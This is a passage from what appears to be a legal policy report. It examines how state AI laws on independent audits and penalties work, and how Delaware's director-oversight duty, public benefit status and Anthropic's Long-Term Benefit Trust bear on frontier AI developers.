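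The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises, without taking notes or removing anything. These precautions are reasonable for documents that might help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for the auditor to support a finding that the developer later disputes. The act does not expressly give the auditor access to the model, and nothing in the list of required contents calls for testing the model.

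The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also explain the method, list the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The auditor checks compliance only with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries sent to the state about risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the act's requirements. But the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in section 15, and protection for whistleblowers is in section 20. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had hidden an incident from the authorities, unless hiding it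 also broke the company's framework or involved a false statement.

The ban on misleading statements could occasionally lead an auditor to assess, indirectly, whether a company's safety measures are adequate. If Northlight told the public that its virology test reliably detects dangerous models, an auditor would have to ask whether that was true, or at least whether Northlight reasonably believed it in good faith. A careful company can avoid this scrutiny by making modest claims.

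Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can black out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its cybersecurity or endanger public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act does not give them a straightforward right to demand the unredacted report, although legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some, because the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" those offices from freedom of information requests. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, which would at least preserve it for a lawsuit.

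Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act, and the auditor has no duty to alert the state if it finds something alarming.

### What a violation costs

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. These maximums are small relative to revenue even for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and nearly negligible for a leading developer. The revenue figure in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) comes from unnamed sources, so the last column is only a rough guide.

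| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $70 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2 percent | 0.0014 percent |
| $3 million | 0.6 percent | 0.0043 percent |

A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. It would take in enough to pay the higher penalty in less than 23 minutes.

For a first offence, skipping the audit could cost less than having one. Ten auditors working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks at $400 an hour would cost $1.92 million, nearly twice the maximum penalty. These figures are invented, but they are not high for specialist work. On the same assumptions, missing a second audit could cost more than complying, because the maximum penalty rises to $3 million.

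The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, but the act does not specify whether a breach that affects many tests counts once or many times. If Northlight ran 40 internal tests without the isolation it had promised in its framework, the attorney general could treat them as one violation worth at most $1 million. Counting each test separately, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 39, would raise the maximum to $118 million.

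Bad publicity may still harm a developer more than the fine, but only if the auditor states the finding plainly and the developer does not redact it.

### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires any developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

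Its independence rules are more detailed than those of Illinois. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client company during the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations.

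The rules on auditors going to work for their clients became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client next year therefore still has a reason to be lenient. This is a serious weakness because so few people are qualified to do this work and AI companies can pay far more than audit firms.

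SB 813 adds a voluntary higher credential by letting assessors seek designation as independent verification organisations. These are outside assessors that government designates or licenses to judge AI systems or developers. The act tells the same agency to write the criteria for designation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs enough technical experts and is free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay the applicant market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity.

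SB 813 was originally much bolder. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the summary of an early version, in which private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification and encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier, since a certificate from any approved body would have provided the same protection.

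According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, a later version counted two things as covered audits: a check of whether an AI system complied with state law, and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The second could have come close to a judgement of adequacy. The enacted definition covers only the controls needed to comply with state law. A designated organisation may still offer a company a deeper risk assessment, but the act does not require anyone to buy one.

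The final text also dropped the presumption of reasonable care. Under it, a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The lawyers on Mondaq admit that the exact meaning is unclear and suggest that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company's defense, because if it warned of a fault, anyone the fault later injured could use that warning as evidence. Companies that expect an audit to find faults may conclude that they are legally safer without one.

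The California register may not cover the audits that Illinois requires. California's definition concerns compliance with "state law", and auditors must list the California laws under which they work. A firm that audits developers only under the Illinois act could probably argue that it does not need to register.

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward several deadlines by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must also open the register during 2027, although the Mondaq article gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

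The order also told the agency to work with national experts on recommendations for stronger measures, due by 16 November 2026. It asked them to consider whether California should:

- place verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices;
- have them independently verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- introduce a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
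- extend incident reporting to cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

Verifying risk assessments would come much closer to judging adequacy than anything in the two laws. Placing assessors inside the companies would let them learn of problems sooner. A yearly audit would have examined the events before the Hugging Face break-in months too late, whereas an assessor working in the building might have heard about the suspicious activity within days. These assessors could start to see things as the company's managers do, as bank examiners can after years at one bank, but regular rotation would help. Either measure would need another statute to bind every developer, because SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating AI in California.

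### Federal proposals and European rules

At the federal level, the White House accord's external-auditor layer is only a promise, and Congress has not passed an audit duty for frontier developers. The pending FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would reportedly require yearly compliance audits for frontier developers and licensed assessors for the largest of them. That would recognise that auditing compliance and assessing developers are different jobs. Licensing would also let the government bar an assessor from practising if it assessed its clients too favourably, a power Illinois lacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer has preferred to have the government review the models itself.

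Government reviewers do not depend on the developer's fees, and some have access to classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons that private auditors cannot see. But a government agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Its leaders also answer to politicians, who may want a domestic company to release its model before a foreign rival does. A private assessor licensed by the government avoids some of this political pressure but is paid by the developer.

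A federal law could replace the Illinois audit without Congress overriding the state. Section 17 of the Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. The federal text must require independent audits of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and of its incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House accord would not qualify, because nobody has to follow it and it does not cover incident reporting. A developer that chooses to comply this way and then breaks the federal standard also violates the Illinois act, so even a voluntary federal guideline could become enforceable in Illinois.

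The EU relies more on model tests. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to doing their own evaluations. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts it appoints. The EU already has a form of government review, but the Commission decides when to use it.

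### What happened when other laws required audits

These AI audit duties are all too new to have a track record. The best evidence about mandatory audits comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as developers will in Illinois. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

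- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

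The same audit firms often worked under both systems at once. They reported accurately on factories in the new system while still misreporting the others, so they clearly knew how to do an honest audit. They had no reason to do one until someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work.

This is strong evidence, because random assignment rules out that cleaner factories chose stricter auditors. But the researchers introduced most of the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The factories also had more to lose from an honest report than an AI developer does in Illinois, because the Gujarat regulator could shut them down.

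The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a reading, but no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate. Repeat checks would work better for compliance, because a second auditor could look at the same test logs and minutes and see whether the first one described them accurately.

New York City's experience is also discouraging, because researchers found few published audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, or fewer than one for every 20 employers,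 and 13 of the notices that the law also requires.

The researchers could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might believe that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with auditors, reported that they struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

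The city hardly looked for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

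Illinois should avoid the worst of this because its audit requirement depends on computing power and revenue, which leave a company much less room to decide that the law does not apply to it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement each year, and the state will publish a list of those that do. An official could take an afternoon to compare that list with the audit reports the state has received. Reading the reports critically will take much longer and require people who understand them.

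The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest comparison in subject matter because it applies to some of the same technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same firm can audit a company for at most ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to explain what it will change, or why it will not follow a recommendation.

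These audits go beyond procedure because the law requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they identify. An auditor checking compliance therefore has to consider whether the measures work. A legislature can require compliance auditors to assess whether a company's measures are adequate by putting a substantive standard into the law. The Illinois act sets few such standards, so its auditor has much less to judge.

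The first European audit reports appeared in November 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits and reported failures at major platforms, so auditors will sometimes publicly criticise the companies that pay them. But the law does not define what makes a measure effective, and auditors relied partly on benchmarks that the platforms supplied. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones. The Commission had opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta before the reports came out, so the audits have so far added detail for a regulator that was already active. No good study shows whether they made the platforms safer.

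### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The same three decisions separate the arrangements that worked from those that didn't.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI act | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely |
| California AI laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | A state agency, which can strike auditors off |
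| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The Commission can examine the full report |
| New York City hiring law | The employer or its software supplier | The employer or its supplier | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat before the trial | The factory | The factory | The regulator, weakly |
| Gujarat during the trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Technicians who repeated measurements |
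| American listed companies | The board's audit committee | The company | A public oversight board |

The system for listed companies shows that clients can keep paying their own auditors if other safeguards are strong. Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. The Enron scandal destroyed confidence in that arrangement, partly because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from it for consulting and other services than for the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many such services to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

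*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The American board could inspect some of them, but other auditors were in countries whose governments did not allow inspections. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and more likely to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse them. Like the Gujarat evidence, though, it suggests that auditors do better work when someone may check it.

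Illinois could adopt some of this without building a large new agency. Under its act, large developers already share the cost of administering the law through a fee. Legislators could add the cost of the audits to that fee and let the state assign an auditor from an approved list. A smaller change would give the board of directors, or an independent board committee, the job of hiring the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. The auditor would then no longer depend on the managers whose work it examines, though this would help less at a company whose founder controls the board.

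Random assignment of auditors is harder to defend for AI than for factories, because an auditor of a frontier developer sees secrets that rival companies and foreign governments would like to steal. A developer can fairly refuse a firm that has poor security or also advises a competitor. The state could let each developer strike one or two firms from the list before an auditor is chosen at random. Officials should also receive the unredacted report, as they do in the EU. The public may have to accept some redactions, but an attorney general cannot easily enforce a safety rule using a report that the developer under investigation has redacted.

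### Are there enough auditors?

The most common practical objection to mandatory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to significantly shrink the pool of candidates in the short term. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the act requires. When California considered AB 1405 in 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the audit industry was still developing and that audits are costly, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

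Auditors are in short supply, but Illinois needs relatively few. If ten developers each required a team of ten for three months, the work would equal 25 people employed for a year. The number of covered companies could be higher or lower, and some audits would overlap, but the state does not need thousands of auditors. Illinois also gave companies about 18 months between the signing of the act and the first audit duty. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the time for a trial audit.

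Compliance audits also require less new expertise than the objection assumes. Cybersecurity auditors already check whether technology companies follow their own written controls, and much of the Illinois audit involves the same work on different documents. They could hire a few AI specialists to explain the technical parts. In an adequacy assessment, however, the specialists would have to make the central judgement themselves. If lawmakers want both, it would be sensible to start with compliance and add adequacy once there are more assessors.

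Requiring audits by law would probably increase the number of auditors, as some people argue, because firms train auditors when they are guaranteed customers. But it may not ensure quality. New York City's law also created customers, and people in the resulting market could not agree on what counted as a proper auditor. A register like California's would at least let the state remove the worst firms.

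In such a small market, an audit firm would depend heavily on each client, a problem that training can't solve. A firm whose only income was $2 million from each of four developers would lose a quarter of it if it offended one of them. A large accounting firm could bear that loss more easily, but it may sell those developers other services or buy their AI products for its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has avoided the problem by relying on donations and declining payment from developers for its evaluations. Donations could hardly cover compulsory annual audits of every large developer, but a central fund that all the developers pay into could.

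In Gujarat, the shortage of good audits had little to do with a lack of skilled auditors. Firms that reported false readings for one factory reported accurate ones for another in the same season. Illinois may find in 2028 that it has too few people who understand frontier models. If it also lets developers choose and pay their auditors, more training will not make the audit reports much more honest.

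## What directors must oversee, and when courts hold them liable

Even an honest audit report is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. In a Delaware company, that is ultimately the board, and Delaware's courts have spent thirty years deciding how badly directors can neglect a central danger before they are liable. The oversight duty requires directors to try in good faith to set up and heed a system for monitoring central legal risks. It is older than any AI statute and already covers Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, because both are Delaware corporations, but it is much weaker than its name suggests.

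### Why courts rarely second-guess a risky decision

Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board, a principle that Justice Randy Holland called fundamental in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders can replace the directors but can't order them to release or withhold a model.

Judges generally won't overrule the board. Under the business judgment rule, directors are not liable for a decision that turns out badly if they made it in good faith, without a personal stake, and after a reasonable effort to inform themselves. Chancellor William Allen wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" is no ground for liability if the directors followed a rational process or were honestly trying to serve the company.

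One of Allen's reasons was that directors who fear personal liability would refuse risks that shareholders want them to take. Suppose Northlight, the invented developer, can launch a product with a 60 percent chance of earning $500 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $200 million. On average the launch gains $220 million, so an investor with shares in several hundred companies would want Northlight to go ahead. A director who might have to repay the $200 million from her own savings would refuse. Allen also thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to evaluate business decisions, and he saw little moral basis for shareholders to complain of poor judgement, since they could have elected other directors.

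These are good reasons when shareholders bear the loss, but they are much weaker when a model might help someone release a virus. The people at risk did not elect Northlight's directors, and they can't spread the danger across several hundred companies. Company law mostly leaves their protection to regulators and tort law.

### Who can sue, and who gets the money

When directors harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Because directors seldom vote to sue themselves, Delaware lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, but any damages go to the company.

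A shareholder who has not first asked the board to sue must show that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide impartially. The outcome can depend on a single director, as it did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. To pursue the chief executive, the shareholder needed eight compromised directors, and the lower court had found only seven. Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court added an eighth, who owed his whole career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after that director.

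Directors are also compromised if they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, and shareholders who bring oversight suits usually argue this. The court considers the argument before any trial and draws reasonable inferences from the facts in the complaint in the shareholder's favor. Most oversight suits end at that stage, and those that survive usually settle. The leading cases are therefore much more informative about what could make directors liable than about what any director actually did.

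Many Delaware companies also have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder who wants damages from the directors of such a company has to prove one or the other.

### How the courts built the duty

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing among their employees. *Caremark* narrowed that ruling. Federal prosecutors had accused Caremark, a health care company, of paying doctors to send it patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to supervise the business.

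Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them the information they need, including whether the company is obeying the law. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so would make them liable. He thought it very unlikely that Caremark's directors had breached this duty, since they had an ethics committee, an outside auditor and an internal audit plan. He was deciding only whether to approve a settlement, so he found no one in breach of what is now called the Caremark duty.

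The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions in a fraud. Holland set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

1. They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so do not learn of problems that need their attention.

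Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court classed this as a breach of loyalty, so a charter clause that shields directors from liability for carelessness does not protect them. AmSouth's directors had an officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering rules, a compliance department of nineteen people and yearly presentations to the board, so the court upheld the dismissal of the suit, even though a federal regulator had found the board's oversight inadequate. The oversight duty therefore sets a much lower standard than a regulator might.

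Blue Bell's board had done far less. In 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the minutes of that year's board meetings contain no mention of it. The only reference to sanitation is a manager's report that an outside audit "went well". In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

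The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, outside testing and government inspections. Strine answered that these measures showed, at best, that managers were following standard rules. The measures were not evidence that the board had any way to hear about food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. The court let the claim proceed. An AI developer whose auditors and testers report only to management would have the same problem.

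Boeing was a far larger company with an established committee structure. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. None of the board's committees had the specific task of overseeing airplane safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, according to Study Buddy Pro's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a student case brief. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes.

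Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that the court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, however, the same court held that officers have their own duty of oversight. A chief executive or head of safety who deliberately keeps a serious warning from the board could now be liable even if the directors are not.

### What the settlement changed at Boeing

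Boeing's directors settled the case, and the court approved the terms in March 2022. The company received $237.5 million. Zurn's later opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) lists the changes that Boeing also agreed to make:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors;
- an internal safety organisation reporting to the chief engineer and to that committee;
- regular safety reports from management to the board and the committee;
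- at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety;
- different people as chief executive and as chair of the board.

Boeing's board then discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. A committee would have needed this kind of rule to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face.

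In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing had removed four bolts to repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back or recorded their removal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules.

The board's papers give some idea of how this could happen under such an attentive board. Managers had told the directors that employees were wrongly certifying production steps as complete, and had described the training and tracking meant to stop it. In 2023 they reported that the rate of false certifications had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Reforming the board therefore did not fix the production line within two years. This does not prove that the reforms failed, because nobody knows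 how many accidents they prevented, and Boeing had lost many experienced workers in the pandemic.

Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. Most of the warnings they cited concerned general manufacturing risks that managers were already trying to reduce, or problems unrelated to the missing bolts. She also feared that treating every report as a red flag would punish a board for receiving thorough reports. Her fear is sensible, because directors would ask for fewer reports if they thought the reports might be used against them.

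### Three versions of Northlight

Suppose Northlight's agents break into a hospital's network during a security test. Northlight pays $300 million to settle the resulting claims, and its shareholders sue the directors.

In the first version, Northlight has no safety committee, and two years of board minutes mention its models only in connection with sales. The head of safety warned the chief executive three times, but nobody told the board. These facts are close to those in Blue Bell, so a court would probably let the suit proceed. Shareholders can demand the minutes before they sue. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal board documents, but those would be enough here.

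In the second version, the board receives two consecutive quarterly reports stating that agents have entered other companies' computers, that this probably breaks the law, and that the tests lack the isolation promised in Northlight's safety framework. The directors note the reports but take no action. The shareholders have a strong claim because the directors knowingly ignored warnings about the same kind of misconduct that later caused the loss. The claim would be much weaker if the directors had ordered a repair, even one that failed, because a poor response is not bad faith if they honestly meant it to work.

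In the third version, the directors read the same reports, halt the tests for two weeks, question the head of safety and hire an outside expert. The expert and the company's lawyers conclude that the new isolation is sufficient and the tests are lawful. The board restarts the tests, although the head of safety still thinks the isolation is too weak, and it turns out to be. The directors would almost certainly not be liable, even though the hospital has suffered as much as in the other two versions.

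The result would be different if the lawyers had warned that restarting the tests would break California's law and the directors had gone ahead because the maximum fine was only $1 million. Their careful deliberation would not protect them from liability, because directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law for profit. The Court of Chancery relied on that rule in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money.

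The rule makes the small fines in the state AI laws a somewhat stronger deterrent. Skipping the Illinois audit could cost a company less than paying for it, but a board that knowingly skipped it to save money would breach its duty of loyalty. Shareholders who sued for damages would still have to show that the decision cost the company money.

### Does the duty already require a safety committee?

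Safety is arguably as central to a company whose main product is a frontier model as it was to Blue Bell. In both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the absence of a safety committee was part of the evidence against the directors. These points suggest, but do not establish, that a Delaware AI developer already has a legal duty to create one.

Directors have wide discretion in designing a monitoring system, and Strine treated a committee as one possible part of it, alongside regular reports to the board and outside monitors. If Northlight's full board spent two hours on safety every quarter and received candid reports, it would probably meet its duty without a committee. The duty also doesn't require a committee to be independent of management or to have any power to stop a release.

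Safety and compliance committees have instead tended to come from settlements. Boeing's did, and the *Caremark* settlement required a compliance committee of four directors, although Caremark already had a committee that did similar work and Allen described the settlement's benefits as "very modest". In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to set up a board committee on risk and compliance to settle a shareholder suit over antitrust violations. The prospect of such suits may persuade other boards to create committees voluntarily, since directors who can show that they had a working committee usually get the case dismissed.

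A statute requiring a committee could therefore add to existing law by applying before anyone was hurt, specifying the committee's powers, and letting a public official enforce the requirement. A state other than Delaware that tried this would have to contend with the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders.

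### Legal risk and business risk

Courts apply the oversight duty much more readily to legal risk, the danger that the company will break the law, than to business risk, the danger that a lawful plan will go wrong. After the financial crisis, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee huge losses on risky mortgages. In a 2022 case over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, it held that a board may decide how much to spend on stopping crimes by outsiders, unless a law requires otherwise. By then, no Delaware court had held directors liable for failing to oversee business risk alone, although the judge thought it possible in an extreme case.

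Without a safety statute, much of the danger from AI would count as business risk. If a criminal used Northlight's model to design a weapon, the directors could say that they had considered the risk of misuse and accepted it. A test that broke into other people's computers would be different, because laws against unauthorised access already exist.

The new state laws turn some business risks into legal ones. In California, for example, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law. Directors who learn of such violations and ignore them can no longer say that they were taking a business risk. But releasing a dangerous model under a permissive framework may still be lawful, and then the decision remains a business judgement. Because the developer writes its own framework, it largely decides which risks become legal ones, which gives it another reason to promise less.

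The laws may also make it harder for directors to avoid learning of violations. Blue Bell's board could claim ignorance partly because the food safety rules did not require anyone to report to it. Under the California and Illinois acts, employees' anonymous safety reports must reach the directors. An Illinois auditor's finding of a material deviation would also be a much clearer red flag than most of those in the second Boeing case. Boeing's directors had heard that the FAA had sent the company letters of investigation and other notices, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about.

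That part of the ruling gives managers an incentive to send the board vague reports. Directors may be liable if managers send them nothing, but a vague report may protect them better than a precise one. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring the auditor to send its full findings straight to the board.

The bigger limitation is that the duty protects the company. Three people died in the Blue Bell outbreak, but the shareholders sued over the money they lost when the company had to raise emergency funds on bad terms. If a model did terrible harm to the public at little cost to its developer, even a successful oversight suit might recover little.

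Shareholders have brought oversight claims against directors of companies that build frontier models, but the best-known claims concern older legal risks. One is the Alphabet antitrust case. Another is a suit over privacy violations at Meta, which current and former directors and officers settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. A suit about model safety would be easier to bring if the developer had clearly broken a safety statute than if its directors had accepted a danger that no law forbade.

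### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

Public benefit status mostly protects directors who choose caution. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders could hardly complain that it had considered the public. An ordinary board has much of the same protection, because it can argue that a disaster would hurt the company's long-term value. The difference is greatest when the company is being sold. An ordinary board that has decided to sell control must usually seek the best price for shareholders, while a public benefit board can also weigh other interests.

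The status does much less to stop a board from taking risks. Delaware law treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. Directors who weighed an extra month of testing against $2 billion in lost sales and chose the sales would probably be safe from liability. OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general are stricter, requiring its directors to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions.

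Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, because under the statute directors owe them no duty related to the public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2 percent. At a private company worth $500 billion, shareholders would need $10 billion of stock, and investors with that much at stake may be the least likely to object that the board put too much weight on profit. These thresholds don't apply to ordinary oversight claims.

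### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it or give them a reason to put it first. The company therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It has announced the appointments of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and, later, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

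The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and that number was designed to grow into a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They also advise the company's leaders, but they are not a board safety committee and can't order anyone to delay a release. If they thought the board was reckless, they could replace the directors they had chosen, though the new ones might not act differently. Replacing directors could influence the company's direction over several years, but it would be far too slow to stop a dangerous test that was about to start.

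The Trust does address a weakness in the oversight duty. Courts examine what directors did, but shareholders normally choose the directors, and most shareholders want profit. The Trust lets people who won't gain from a launch choose some of the directors. The directors they choose still have the same legal duties as the others, and they depend on the company's staff for information.

Anthropic adopted the Trust voluntarily and no AI statute requires the company to keep it, so Anthropic and its shareholders can change it. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic says the required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but its public description does not give the figures.

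Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic listed on a stock market. The company has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a public version would have to describe the voting rights of each class of shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that no public version had appeared by 6 September 2026 and that the founders' voting terms were still unknown. Listing would also let a shareholder with $2 million of stock sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Such a suit currently requires a 2 percent stake in a very valuable company.

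## Conditions imposed on a single company by courts and attorneys general

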